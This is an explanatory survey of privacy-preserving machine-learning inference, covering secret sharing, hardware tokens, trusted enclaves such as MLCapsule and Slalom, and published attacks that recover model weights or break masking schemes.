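Computing on an input, rather than looking something up, requires secret sharing. *CryptPEFT* (2025), a system for private inference, uses additive secret sharing, which splits a number into random shares that add up to it. For a grey pixel with brightness 200, with arithmetic again wrapping around at 256, the phone draws 77 at random, sends it to server A, and sends the difference, 123, to server B. This is the one-time pad again, with the key, 77, going to a second company.

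The servers can add shared numbers without communicating with each other. Suppose a second pixel has brightness 50, and its shares are 180 for A and 126 for B. Server A adds its two shares and gets 257, which wraps around to 1. Server B adds its two and gets 249. The phone adds 1 and 249 to get 250, the sum of the two pixels. Neither server has seen the pixels or their sum.

In the same way, a server can multiply its share by a known weight. If the provider also wants to hide the weights from the other server, it can split them into shares too, but then the servers have to exchange messages to multiply. The steps between a network's layers are even harder because they aren't simple sums. According to *CryptPEFT*, systems usually approximate them with combinations of private additions, multiplications and comparisons.

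*On the Structure of the Privacy Hierarchy*, by Chor, Geréb-Graus and Kushilevitz, restates a general result by two groups of researchers. If N parties follow a suitable protocol, they can compute any function of their finite inputs so that no group of fewer than half of them learns anything beyond its own inputs and the result, even with unlimited computing power. This doesn't protect a user and a provider on their own, because one party is already half of two. Adding one independent helper is enough, because each of the three parties is then protected from any one of the others.

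The difficulty is making sure the helper is independent. If servers A and B share their numbers, they can add 77 and 123 and read the pixel without the user noticing. Chor, Goldreich and colleagues argue that collusion is too risky for the servers, because getting caught would damage them as fraud damages a bank. They also say that a user who stands to lose more than the servers should not rely on this deterrent. Someone with a photo of a suspicious mole might well be in that position, particularly if the provider chose the helper.

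Using two companies doesn't make privacy perfect either, unless the random shares are truly random. *SharedRequest* (2026), a design for querying language models, assumes that the service provider and a second party, the noise sampler, do not collude. The user's private details reach the noise sampler encrypted, and the random mask that hides the response comes from a short seed, so the privacy is only computational.

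### Giving up part of each secret

In the scheme by Deng and colleagues, the phone sends the server a few sums of the input's numbers. The scheme needs no second company and assumes no limit on computing power, but it gives up part of the user's privacy and part of the model's secrecy. *Information Theoretic Private Inference in Quantized Models* (Raviv, Bitar and Yaakobi, 2022) presented the original version and proved how much privacy and secrecy the two sides must give up between them.

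A quantized model restricts its weights to a small set of values, here +1 and −1. Many models begin by computing a weighted sum of the input's n numbers, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. The server needs this sum to run the rest of the model and then send the user the answer. In the scheme, the server first publishes some information about its weights, and the user's phone replies with ℓ sums. The provider's loss is the number of bits this information reveals about the weights, and the user's loss is ℓ.

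Suppose a version from Deng and colleagues is applied to four numbers with weights +1, −1, −1, −1. The server divides the weights into two blocks of two and flips both signs in any block whose first weight is −1. The first block stays as +1, −1. The second becomes +1, +1, and the server records that it flipped this block. It then publishes only the second sign of each block, a total of two bits.

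Suppose the input is 3, 5, 2, 4. The phone computes 3 − 5 = −2 for the first block and 2 + 4 = 6 for the second, and sends both sums. The server flipped the second block, so it changes the sign of the second sum and adds −2 and −6 to get −8, which is the correct weighted sum, 3 − 5 − 2 − 4. The user still doesn't know which blocks the server flipped, so four sets of weights remain possible. The server has learned only the two sums about the input.

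The two losses in this example are two bits and two sums, which add up to four, the number of inputs. Raviv and colleagues prove that the losses can never add up to less than the number of inputs, n, if the server combines the sums by a polynomial formula. For the formula to work on every input, the list of true weights must be a combination of the ℓ lists of coefficients that the phone used. At most 2^ℓ lists of +1s and −1s are such combinations. The user knows the phone's coefficients, so at most ℓ bits of the weights remain secret, and the published information must have revealed at least n − ℓ bits.

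With n = 1,000 and one sum, the server publishes 999 bits, which is nearly the whole list of weights. With 1,000 sums, it publishes nothing and the phone uploads the whole input. The number of sums therefore determines where the scheme falls between shipping the model and uploading the photo.

Raviv and colleagues give the example of a network with 1,000 inputs and ten weighted sums in its first layer. If the phone sends ten numbers for each weighted sum, the server learns 100 sums of the input and has to publish 9,900 of the first layer's 10,000 bits. The remaining 100 bits leave 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities for that layer, and the later layers stay hidden. Even an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power learns nothing more from the published bits, so the server can post them on its website once for all users.

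The provider gives away 99% of the first layer in this example, so the scheme suits models whose value lies in the later layers. The user's loss of privacy is harder to judge, because the measure counts the sums the phone sends, not what they reveal. For example, some simple classifiers take the label from the sign of a single weighted sum, so the server learns the label even if the phone sends only that number.

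*Gecko* (2026) also gives up part of the model's secrecy by making one component public and keeping another private. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to assess how much about the model's predictions could remain unknown to someone who sees the public component. Its experiments test this split against attacks that try to learn the private component.

### Tokens that forget

A tamper-proof token is a small device whose holder can use it but can't open it or read what it stores. *Founding Cryptography on Tamper-Proof Hardware Tokens* (Goyal, Ishai and colleagues, 2010) uses a very simple kind that Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum had introduced earlier. This token stores two values, accepts one bit, outputs the value the bit selects, and then permanently stops working.

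This token solves the toy skin problem. The provider stores a₀ and a₁ in it and mails it to the user. For a pale mole, the user enters 0, and the token outputs a₀ and erases a₁. Even with unlimited computing power, the user can't recover a₁, because nothing they hold depends on it any longer. The provider learns nothing about the user's input, because the user sends nothing back.

The provider needs the token to resist tampering, and the user needs it to have no way of reporting back. The user can be more confident of this with a sealed token that has no radio than with a phone connected to the internet. Goyal and colleagues mention work by Damgård, Nielsen and Wichs on tokens that can send a limited number of bits back to their maker.

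A real classifier needs many tokens. Goyal and colleagues prove that a single batch of them, sent from the provider to the user, is enough for any function a computer can evaluate in a reasonable time. The guarantee is statistical, so it holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power, even if the provider built some of the tokens dishonestly.

The tokens must record that they have been used. A stateless token, which answers any number of queries and keeps no record, can't provide this guarantee, because an unbounded user can query it until they learn everything it does. For the toy classifier, two queries would be enough.

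*Lower Bounds in the Hardware Token Model* (Agrawal, Ananth and colleagues, 2013) shows that, for some functions, this guarantee requires at least as many one-bit tokens as there are bits in the sender's input. If this bound applied to a classifier with a million eight-bit weights, the provider would have to send at least eight million tokens for each photo.

### A model of attested execution

One reusable chip that runs any program is far more practical. Pass, Shi and Tramèr (2017), in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*, describe such chips by an idealised model with two main operations:

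- Install takes a program, creates an enclave for it and returns an identifier.
- Resume takes that identifier and an input, runs the program, and returns the output with a signature. The signature covers the identifier, the program and the output. The enclave keeps its memory for the next call.

The signature serves as the attestation that the provider checks before it releases the weights. MLCapsule uses hardware in this way.

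Because the enclave remembers earlier calls, it can also refuse to answer after ten paid checks. Pass and colleagues prove that whoever holds the machine learns no more than they would by sending queries to a program that keeps such a count. Stateless tokens and ideal software obfuscation, which would make a program's code unreadable, cannot enforce this limit, because the holder of a stateless program can always restart it.

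Unlike the one-time tokens, this method gives the model only computational protection. A user with unlimited computing power could derive the manufacturer's signing key from the public key used to check the signatures, imitate an enclave and ask the provider for the weights.

Pass and colleagues also studied protocols that stay secure when they run alongside any others, which is a stronger requirement than privacy in a single run. They were surprised to find that two parties can compute any function in this way if both have a secure processor, but not if only one does. This is because all the chips share the manufacturer's key, so a signed message proves to outsiders that somebody with a genuine chip took part. If everyone has a chip, anyone could have produced the message, so it proves nothing. A phone that sends attestations to a provider without such a chip therefore leaves evidence that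 someone with a chip took part, although it needn't reveal anything about the photo. Pass and colleagues get round the limit by adding a trusted public reference string and replacing the plain attestation with a proof that the party can deny having made.

The results hold for the idealised chip. Pass and colleagues say they don't claim any existing processor matches it, and they leave each manufacturer to state which attacks its chip withstands.

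Pass and colleagues also consider a much weaker chip, the transparent enclave, which Tramèr and others had proposed. An attacker on the machine sees everything inside the enclave except the manufacturer's signing key. The chip can still prove which program produced an output. They show that if both parties have such a chip, they can make commitments, in which one party fixes a value while keeping it hidden and reveals it later.

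A transparent enclave on the user's phone would expose the weights to the user, defeating the provider's purpose in using the hardware. The leak would stay on the phone, so it would not affect the user's privacy from the provider. If the enclave were on the provider's server, the same leak would expose the user's photo to the provider.

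## The MLCapsule design and its argument for perfect privacy

MLCapsule puts the provider's weights in an enclave on the user's machine, and the enclave answers queries without revealing the weights. Hanzlik and colleagues released the design in 2018, revised it in 2019, and published a shorter version at a computer vision workshop in 2021. The shorter version keeps the claim of perfect privacy but leaves out the proof about the model. Their prototype runs on a desktop PC with Intel SGX, but the design would work on any TEE that offers isolation, sealing and attestation.

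### Setup: getting the weights into the enclave

Suppose the skin company sells a package of ten checks to a user with a suitable laptop. Setup works as follows:

1. The user downloads two programs. The enclave program, which the provider writes, will handle the weights and the photo. The service app is an ordinary program that starts the enclave and passes data in and out. The provider can supply the service app too, but the user may prefer to write it or get it from someone they trust.
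2. Before running anything, the user can read the enclave program's code and see what it would send to the provider.
3. The enclave starts and generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and outputs the public one, and the processor signs an attestation that covers both the program and the public key.
4. The provider checks the attestation, encrypts the weights with the public key and sends them to the laptop. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
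5. The enclave seals the weights together with a counter and a limit of ten, and the service app stores the sealed file on disk.

The laptop then doesn't need to contact the provider until the ten checks run out. A user could try to get more by starting a new enclave, whose counter would start at zero. Hanzlik and colleagues explain in the 2021 version that this wouldn't work, because the provider can also check the user's account and will send the weights to each customer only once. The provider therefore knows who its customers are, even if it never sees their photos.

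### Classifying a photo, one layer at a time

To check a mole, the user gives the photo to the service app, which restarts the enclave and loads the sealed file. The enclave compares the counter with the limit and returns an error if no checks are left. Otherwise it runs the classifier, returns the label and seals the updated counter.

SGX left the program about 90 MB of memory on the prototype's processor, too little for large image classifiers. Hanzlik and colleagues therefore run the network one layer at a time. For each layer, the enclave allocates memory, copies in the sealed weights, unseals them, does the layer's computation and frees the memory.

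Even a single layer can be too big for the enclave's memory. A dense layer, in which every input affects every output, has 4,096 × 4,096 weights if it has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. At four bytes each, the weights fill 64 MB, and the sealed copy needs another 64 MB while the enclave unseals it. This layer took one second to run at first, and 0.097 seconds once the enclave unsealed the weights in 2 MB pieces.

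Running the layers separately also weakens security. Schlögl and Böhme (2020) argue in *eNNclave* that an attacker can steal the model one layer at a time, because every layer's input and output pass between the enclave and ordinary memory.

The weights of a dense layer might be easy to extract. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. If the enclave accepts any numbers as the layer's input, the user can feed it only zeros, and the layer returns the constants. Changing one input to 1 then changes each output by the weight attached to that input. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, 4,097 runs reveal all 16.8 million weights. The attack takes more work if the network replaces negative outputs with zero, as many do. A user who can only query the whole classifier has no comparable shortcut. The enclave could block this attack by sealing the values it passes from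 one layer to the next. Schlögl and Böhme know of no analysis of how far attacks on single layers can go.

### What the enclave costs in time

Hanzlik and colleagues timed VGG-16, a large image classifier, and MobileNet, a small one designed for phones, and averaged the results over 100 runs.

| Network | In the enclave | Same code without SGX | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1,145 ms | 736 ms | 1.6 |
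| MobileNet | 427 ms | 197 ms | 2.2 |

The slowdown varies by type of layer. Convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights across the image, mostly took about 1.2 times as long in the enclave, and 2.3 times in the worst case. Dense layers took up to 25 times as long. A dense layer uses each weight only once, so it does little computation for each weight the enclave has to unseal, whereas a convolutional layer reuses each weight at many positions in the image. Hanzlik and colleagues suspect that the compiler also contributes, because it seems to optimise ordinary code better than enclave code. With optimisation switched off, the dense layers took only about three times as long.

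These ratios probably understate the slowdown in a real product. Standard software such as TensorFlow relies on operating system features that enclave code can't reach, so the enclave used a lightweight library, and the unprotected version used the same one. Schlögl and Böhme ran a similar VGG-16 in TensorFlow in 74 ms, a tenth of the unprotected time in the table, although they had a newer processor. A one-second wait is fine for someone checking a mole but too long for an app that analyses live video.

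### Train, Obtain, Provide and Classify

For the security proof, Hanzlik and colleagues reduce the design to four algorithms:

- Train: the provider turns its training data into a model, which consists of a public architecture and secret weights.
- Obtain: the user loads the enclave program and runs its setup command. The result is a request that contains the new public key and the attestation.
- Provide: the provider verifies the attestation and encrypts the weights with the public key. The architecture and the encrypted weights together form the "hidden" model, which goes to the user.
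- Classify: the user passes the hidden model and an input to the enclave, which decrypts the weights, runs the model and returns the answer.

The design is correct if Classify always gives the same answer as the original model would.

As written, Provide verifies the processor's signature but doesn't explicitly compare the program's fingerprint with the expected one. The provider must also make this comparison, because otherwise a user could get an attestation for a program of their own that reveals its private key. The 2021 version does mention that the provider checks for the correct enclave.

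### The model secrecy game and its proof

Hanzlik and colleagues define model secrecy by a game between a challenger, who plays the provider, and an adversary, who plays a dishonest user.

The challenger trains a model and shows the adversary its architecture. The adversary requests the model and receives either a real hidden model or a fake produced by a simulator without access to the weights. The adversary may then submit inputs and read the answers, which come from the enclave if the hidden model is real, or directly from the trained model, as they would on a server, if it is fake. Finally, the adversary guesses whether it received the real hidden model or the fake.

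If no adversary can do noticeably better than a coin flip, the real hidden model is no more useful to a thief than the fake one, which contains nothing about the weights. The proof starts from the real case and turns it into the fake one in small steps:

1. Stop the game if the adversary produces a valid attestation without running the enclave program. This almost never happens, because the adversary would have to forge an attestation.
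2. Answer the adversary's queries directly from the model instead of through the enclave. The answers are the same, so the adversary notices nothing.
3. Replace the encrypted weights with an encryption of zero. An adversary who noticed the difference could break the encryption, since the private key is inside the enclave.

The adversary now has the same things as in the fake case: a file that doesn't depend on the weights, and answers that a server would have given anyway. The model therefore stays secret if nobody can forge an attestation and nobody can tell which of two messages a ciphertext contains, even if they chose both messages.

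Both assumptions hold only against adversaries with realistic computing power, which is usual when a reusable chip protects the model. Most providers would accept this limit.

The theorem also covers a simpler program than the one a customer would run. The program in the proof has no counter, so the proof doesn't show that the user is limited to ten checks. It also returns only the final answer, whereas the prototype handles each layer separately. The game lets the adversary choose inputs but always uses the original encrypted weights. A real user could alter the ciphertext, give it to the enclave and study the answers, and the proof's assumption about encryption is too weak to rule out this attack. SGX's sealing detects such tampering, so this is more of a gap in the proof than in the prototype.

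The proof assumes ideal hardware. Hanzlik and colleagues acknowledge that it gives no protection against side channels such as timing, and in their 2019 revision they advise against using the SGX chips then available because of an attack called Foreshadow.

### The argument for the user's privacy

Hanzlik and colleagues define no such game and prove no theorem for the privacy of the photo. They argue for it in one short paragraph. The classifier runs on the user's machine, and the user can inspect the enclave's code for commands that communicate with the provider and can stop the program. Classification doesn't require contact with the provider. They conclude that MLCapsule "perfectly protects the user input". In the 2019 revision, they call perfect privacy one of the design's main advantages over cryptographic methods, which usually lack it.

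The design therefore comes with a proof of the weaker of its two guarantees and an informal argument for the stronger one, perfect privacy. Perfect privacy follows immediately if the provider receives nothing. Showing that the provider receives nothing is harder, because it depends on a particular program and machine, which a theorem about abstract algorithms doesn't describe.

The argument for perfect privacy depends on the model running locally, not on the enclave, which protects the provider from the user. An ordinary offline app gives the user the same privacy from the provider, and the user can watch everything it does.

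Hiding the model from the user can conflict with keeping the user's inputs private. Hanzlik and colleagues mention that a provider could hide the architecture as well as the weights, using tools that keep the enclave's code secret. But a user who can't read the code can't check whether it sends messages to the provider, so this option would remove part of the argument for input privacy.

Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

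1. The program has no path by which it can send out the input or anything that depends on it.
2. The user can verify this.
3. Nothing else on or near the device observes the computation.
4. The result, and any messages the device sends later, reveal nothing about the input to anyone else.

If premises 1, 3 and 4 hold exactly, nothing that anyone but the user observes depends on the photo. Privacy itself doesn't require premise 2, because a program that lets no information out is private whether or not anyone has checked it. But a user who can't check it has to trust the provider's claim, as they would if they uploaded the photo. A user who worries only about the provider can relax premise 3, as long as no other observer passes information to the provider. Later sections compare these premises with the evidence.

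### Defences that remember the user's photos

Some of MLCapsule's extra features call into question the premises of its privacy argument. A user can copy even a secret model by sending it many well-chosen queries, so Hanzlik and colleagues show that the enclave can run defences against this. One of them, Prada, keeps a collection of the user's past queries and adds each new one that differs enough from the rest. The collection grows steadily with ordinary use, but most queries from someone copying the model aren't added, and Prada uses this difference to detect the attack.

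The enclave would thus keep a sealed archive of the user's photos that the user can't open. Hanzlik and colleagues tested Prada with 3,000 stored queries. Comparing a new query with all of them took about 35 ms for tiny images and 2.2 seconds for colour images of 215 by 215 pixels.

As long as the archive stays on the laptop, the provider still sees nothing. But Hanzlik and colleagues also point out that each enclave belongs to a particular person, so the provider could identify customers who attack the model, and expel or prosecute them. They don't explain how the provider would learn of an attack. If the enclave sent even a one-bit alarm, that bit would depend on the user's inputs, and premise 1 would be false. An innocent user who photographed the same mole every day might set off the alarm.

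### Paying per query with a hash

With the counter, the provider can sell queries only in batches. The 2019 revision adds an online option for users who want to buy them one at a time. The user's machine computes a function of the input and sends the result to the provider. The provider charges for the query and signs the result, and the enclave runs the model only if it gets a valid signature for that input.

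Hanzlik and colleagues require the function to be collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can find two inputs with the same result. This prevents the user from using one signature for two queries. The function must also be lossy, so that the result contains little of the information in the input. They propose a cryptographic hash, like the fingerprint in an attestation, and say that this option offers security guarantees similar to those of the offline mode.

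This does not hold for the user's privacy. Suppose the classifier takes 20 yes/no symptoms instead of a photo. There are then 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs. A laptop can hash all of them in about a second, and with 32-byte hashes the list takes up 34 MB. The provider can look up any hash it receives in this list and read off the patient's symptoms, and so can anyone else who sees the hash. Adding the patient's sex and an age from 0 to 99 multiplies the number of inputs by 200, so hashing them all takes a few minutes.

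The provider needs a collision-resistant hash for billing, but collision resistance also makes the attack reliable, because practically every hash in the list belongs to only one input. The hash is lossy, but that doesn't protect the user's input when there are so few possible inputs to try.

The option breaks perfect privacy because different inputs produce different messages. It also breaks computational privacy, because the adversary in the privacy guessing game can hash both inputs, compare the hashes with the message, and guess correctly every time.

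This is also true of photos, although in practice a new photo is much safer than a list of symptoms because nobody can try every possible image. The provider can still recognise any photo it already has, perhaps because the user once emailed it to a clinic that shares its records. It can also tell when a user submits the same file twice.

A better function would mix in fresh randomness. Schlögl and Böhme mention signed commitments as a way to meter queries, and some commitments hide their contents perfectly. In a simple example with one symptom, let x be 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The laptop draws a random r from 0 to 10 and sends the remainder when 2ˣ × 3ʳ is divided by 23. If the answer is "yes" and r is 2, it sends 2 × 9 = 18. If the answer is "no" and r is 9, it also sends 18, because 3⁹ is 19,683, which leaves a remainder of 18. Every possible message fits "yes" with exactly one value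 of r and "no" with exactly one other, so the provider learns nothing about the answer, whatever its computing power.

The enclave receives x, r and the signature, and checks that they match. A user who found both values of r could get two answers while paying for one, but no ordinary computer is known to be able to find both when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. The billing would then be computationally secure and the contents of the query perfectly private, although the provider would still learn when each query took place. The 2021 version of MLCapsule doesn't include the online option.

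### What later designs protect

Like MLCapsule, most later designs for running models in a TEE on the user's device use hardware to protect the weights and rely on local execution to keep the input private.

The eNNclave system of Schlögl and Böhme protects only some of the weights. It takes a public, pre-trained network and retrains just the last few layers for the provider's task. Those layers run in an enclave and the earlier ones run in ordinary TensorFlow, so no data leaves the enclave between protected layers. With five layers of VGG-16 in the enclave, one classification took 1.3 seconds instead of 0.074, and starting the enclave took more than half of that time. Accuracy on images of indoor scenes fell by 2.6 to 2.8 percentage points because the provider can't adjust the public layers.

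The input to eNNclave stays in ordinary memory until the public layers have processed it, so the enclave doesn't hide it from the operating system. Schlögl and Böhme also consider a malicious provider who wants the input. They argue that even a malicious enclave couldn't leak it, because the user controls everything around the enclave and classification takes place offline. This is also MLCapsule's argument. It is convincing if the machine stays offline, but less convincing if the machine later passes along messages from the enclave that the user can't read.

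*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same priorities to language models on phones. It uses Arm TrustZone to protect the weights, along with intermediate results that might help someone steal them. These results depend on the user's prompt, so the prompt gets some protection as a side effect, but an ordinary app starts each request outside the protected area. Unlike MLCapsule's enclave, the system can use the phone's AI accelerator, so protection slows the model much less. Compared with a similar system outside TrustZone, the models took 5% to 28% longer on average to produce the first word and generated the rest 1% to 5% more slowly.

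Small devices such as medical sensors may also have to prove to someone else that a result is genuine. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) guards the weights and attaches to each result a proof that the recipient can check without seeing the raw input. The protected code can read a camera or sensor directly, so the input needn't pass through the ordinary operating system and is better protected against malware than in MLCapsule. This doesn't protect the input from the provider, who supplies the code that reads the sensor, because Kiri and colleagues assume that the provider is trustworthy. They limit the number of queries with authorisation tokens from the provider. The tokens state what the customer may do and don't require a hash of the input.

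*InferONNX*, by Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis, aims to protect both the model's weights and the user's input. It runs the model in an SGX enclave on a machine that neither the provider nor the user has to trust. The provider uploads a model, the user sends an input over an encrypted connection, and the enclave decrypts both. If the machine isn't the user's own, the input leaves the user's device, and its privacy is computational at best because it depends on encryption and on the enclave. SGX slowed the largest model tested by a factor of 3.65, even with the model already loaded into memory.

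Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis also take premise 1 more seriously than the other designers do. They warn that when a model is compiled into a standalone program, as developers often do for speed, the program could contain malicious code that leaks the user's data through a covert channel, even from inside an enclave. InferONNX therefore accepts models only in ONNX, a standard format that lists the mathematical operations to perform, and a fixed interpreter inside the enclave carries them out. The provider supplies the list and the weights but no code, so the user has to trust only the interpreter and the software around it. The interpreter alone takes up 46 MB, far more than most users could inspect.

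## Masking inputs before an untrusted processor handles them

An enclave can hide the photo from the rest of the machine, but it computes slowly, and the chips that run neural networks fastest are usually outside it. In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) measured the difference in speed on MobileNet, the small classifier that Hanzlik and colleagues also tested. An SGX enclave classified 16 images per second, while a graphics processor (GPU) classified 900.

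If the enclave handed the photo to the GPU unmasked, anyone who controlled the GPU or could read its memory could copy the photo. Slalom prevents this by blinding, in which the enclave adds a random mask to the data, the GPU computes on the masked data, and the enclave removes the mask's effect from the result. The adversary is everything outside the enclave, including the operating system. Tramèr and Boneh designed Slalom for cloud servers, where the adversary also includes the company that runs the server.

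### How Slalom divides the work

Blinding works because most of a network's arithmetic is linear. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights W and adds up the results, so W(x + r) = Wx + Wr. A mask r therefore shifts the result by Wr, which the enclave can subtract. The steps between linear layers are nonlinear. One common step, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero, so subtraction can't recover ReLU(x) from ReLU(x + r). These steps make up only about 1.5% of the computation in VGG16, so the enclave can do them itself.

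Slalom works as follows:

1. It converts weights and inputs to whole numbers by multiplying them by 256 and rounding. From then on, it works with remainders after division by the prime number 16,777,213, which is 2²⁴ − 3.
2. Before the photo arrives, the enclave draws a random mask r for each linear layer and calculates Wr.
3. When the photo arrives, the enclave adds r to the layer's input x and sends x + r to the GPU.
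4. The GPU multiplies by the weights and returns W(x + r).
5. The enclave subtracts Wr, which leaves Wx. It applies the non-linear step and moves on to the next layer, with a new mask.

The conversion in the first step is there for privacy, because a mask can be equally likely to take any value in a finite set of remainders, but not in an unlimited range of decimals. Tramèr and Boneh tested the accuracy of three networks and found that rounding lowered it by at most half a percentage point.

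The GPU might also return wrong answers, which could turn "suspicious" into "benign" but would not unmask the photo. Slalom can detect these with a check that Freivalds published in 1977. The enclave draws a secret random list s, with one number per output, and calculates sW in advance. When the GPU returns a result, the enclave removes the mask to get y and compares s·y with (sW)·x, which are equal if the result is correct. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, one check takes 8,192 multiplications, while the layer takes 16.8 million. Slalom runs the check twice per layer, so a wrong result from a 50-layer network has less than a 1 in 22 billion chance of passing.

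### A photo of two pixels

Suppose the photo has two pixels, x = (4, 7), and the layer has weights W = (2, 3). All arithmetic uses remainders after division by 11. The weighted sum is 2 × 4 + 3 × 7 = 29, so the correct output is 7.

The enclave has drawn the mask r = (9, 6) and calculated Wr = 18 + 18 = 36, which leaves 3. It adds the mask to the photo, gets (13, 13), and sends the remainders, (2, 2). The GPU calculates 2 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 10 and returns it. The enclave subtracts 3 and has 7, the correct output. (The real system uses a prime larger than any value in the network, so the remainder is the value itself.)

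This is a one-time pad, so the pair (2, 2) reveals nothing about the photo. Each of the 121 possible photos has exactly one mask that produces (2, 2), and the enclave is equally likely to draw any of them. For the photo (0, 0), that mask is (2, 2), and for (10, 1) it is (3, 1). The GPU's answer, 10, reveals nothing more, because anyone who knows the weights can calculate it from (2, 2).

As with any one-time pad, the argument needs three conditions:

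- The mask must be uniform. If the enclave drew only numbers from 0 to 5, a masked value of 2 would rule out the pixel values 3 to 7.
- The enclave must use each mask once. If it used (9, 6) again for the photo (5, 7), it would send (3, 2). Subtracting (2, 2) gives (1, 0), which is exactly the difference between the two photos.
- The mask must stay secret.

Slalom uses each mask once, but its privacy guarantee is only computational because the masks aren't truly random. The enclave generates them from a short secret seed with AES, a standard cipher. Tramèr and Boneh first prove that truly random masks would make the GPU's view the same for any two photos. They then argue that an adversary who could tell the views apart when the masks come from the seed could also tell AES's output from random numbers.

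Truly random masks would make the guarantee perfect but take up a lot of memory. For one photo, VGG16 needs 9.1 million mask numbers and 13.6 million numbers to remove their effect. At four bytes each, they fill about 91 MB, roughly all the memory that SGX left for MLCapsule's program. Slalom saves space by regenerating the masks from the seed and storing the other numbers encrypted outside the enclave, so its privacy depends on that encryption too.

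### What Slalom costs, and what it leaves exposed

Using masking alone, Slalom classified images 13 times as fast with VGG16 as the enclave did by itself. When Slalom also checked the GPU's results, it was 10.7 times as fast. With a version of MobileNet adapted for the method, it was 5.0 times as fast without the check and 4.1 times as fast with it.

These figures leave out the preparation, in which the enclave calculates Wr for every linear layer by running the layer itself on the masks instead of the photo. Bruhns, Berndt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Slalom at the Carnival* that preparation and classification together take longer than running the whole network in the enclave. Slalom therefore helps only if the machine has idle time between photos, and a burst of photos can use up its supply of masks. This would hardly matter to someone who checks a mole once a month, since the device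 could prepare overnight.

Bruhns and colleagues also found that Slalom's prototype calculates Wr outside the enclave, and that a comment in its code calls this "obviously insecure". The shortcut doesn't affect the proof, but it breaks the third condition, so the system that Tramèr and Boneh timed did not keep the images private.

Slalom also gives the weights to the GPU, which is fine in the cloud, where the provider owns both. *SpliTEE* (2026) uses the same kind of masking for language models, to protect the user's prompt from a provider that knows the weights and tries to reconstruct it. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) has the same aim but mixes the model's internal values using a secret matrix. An attacker has to work out which of the mixed rows belong together before trying to separate them.

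On the user's own device, Slalom would hide the photo from the GPU but reveal to the user the weights that the enclave was meant to protect for the provider. Designers of on-device systems have therefore looked for ways to disguise the weights as well, and *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes several. For example, ShadowNet shuffles and rescales the weights, and ArrowCloak also adds a mask to them.

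### Masks made from a small fixed set

Fresh masks require a lot of data loading and computation for large language models. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) report that, for one matrix in each layer of LLaMA-3 8B, the enclave has to load 224 MB of weights and compute for 70 milliseconds to calculate the effect of a fresh mask. The alternative is to prepare a small set of secret masks once, store their effects, and combine them in random proportions for each query. With ten stored masks, this takes 0.7 MB and 0.23 milliseconds.

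In tests by Saini and colleagues, the protected model took 187 seconds to produce its first token from a prompt of 128 tokens (words or parts of words) with fresh masks, and 3.61 seconds with stored ones. Across all their tests, fresh masks were 37 to 55 times slower. They conclude that designers who want a usable product have little choice but to use stored masks.

However, the combined masks are no longer uniform. In the two-pixel example, suppose the enclave stores one secret mask, (1, 2), and adds a random multiple of it to each photo. There are now 11 masks for 121 photos, fewer than Shannon's bound requires. The second number in each mask is always twice the first, so doubling the first masked pixel and subtracting the second cancels the mask. With the multiple 3, the photo (4, 7) becomes (7, 2). Doubling 7 and subtracting 2 gives 12, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11.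 The same calculation on the original photo also gives 1. An adversary who knows the pattern learns this number about every photo, whichever multiple the enclave draws.

The stored masks are secret, but repeated use reveals a pattern in the masks built from them. In LLaMA-3 8B, each mask has 14,336 numbers, but masks built from ten stored ones vary in only ten independent directions. This leaves 14,326 independent linear combinations of the data that no mask affects.

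Saini and colleagues show how this flaw affects two kinds of protection. They assume that the TEE itself is flawless and that the attacker owns the device.

The first kind protects the weights. TransLinkGuard locks a language model by shuffling its weights in a secret order. The enclave puts data into the matching order and masks it so that the GPU can't work out the order. Saini and colleagues argue that TransLinkGuard needs stored masks at this scale. They simulated a version with stored masks and recovered the order every time once they knew the pattern. Recovery took about 6 minutes per layer for LLaMA-3 8B, 14 for Gemma 3 27B, 25 for LLaMA-3 70B and 101 for LLaMA-3.1 405B. The unlocked copy of LLaMA-3 8B matched the original's 82.34% score on a mathematics test and ran at 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version.

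The second kind protects the integrity, or correctness, of the GPU's work. Soter and TSQP mix the real data with test data whose correct answers the enclave already knows. Soter builds its tests from ten stored vectors, so they share a pattern that the real data lacks. An attacker who recognises the tests can answer them correctly and falsify everything else. Saini and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation of Soter and say that TSQP uses the same mechanism.

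User inputs weren't the target, since the attacker is the person who types them. Soter and TransLinkGuard wouldn't hide them from the GPU anyway, because Soter disguises its weights but sends the GPU unmasked data, and TransLinkGuard masks the data at only one step in each layer. But a design that relied on stored masks to hide a photo or a prompt would have the same flaw and would leak the input.

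Two simple fixes failed. Using a random subset of the stored masks each time only increased the number of observations the attacker needed. Storing more masks made the attack take proportionally longer, but an enclave with 128 MB of memory can hold at most 56 masks per layer of LLaMA-3 8B.

Saini and colleagues recommend never reusing secret masks but leave open how to do this at an acceptable speed. A trusted server could send the device batches of single-use masks with their effects already calculated, but the device would then need a network connection. If the provider owned the server, the provider would know every mask and could read the input if the masked data ever reached it in a crash report or a backup.

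### A public set of masks

Bruhns and colleagues propose a different way to speed up preparation, called Carnival. The GPU generates a public set of 453 masks and calculates the effect of each. For each photo, the enclave secretly picks a random subset and adds up its masks and their effects. The enclave only does additions, and Bruhns and colleagues estimate that preparation becomes 2.2 to 11 times faster.

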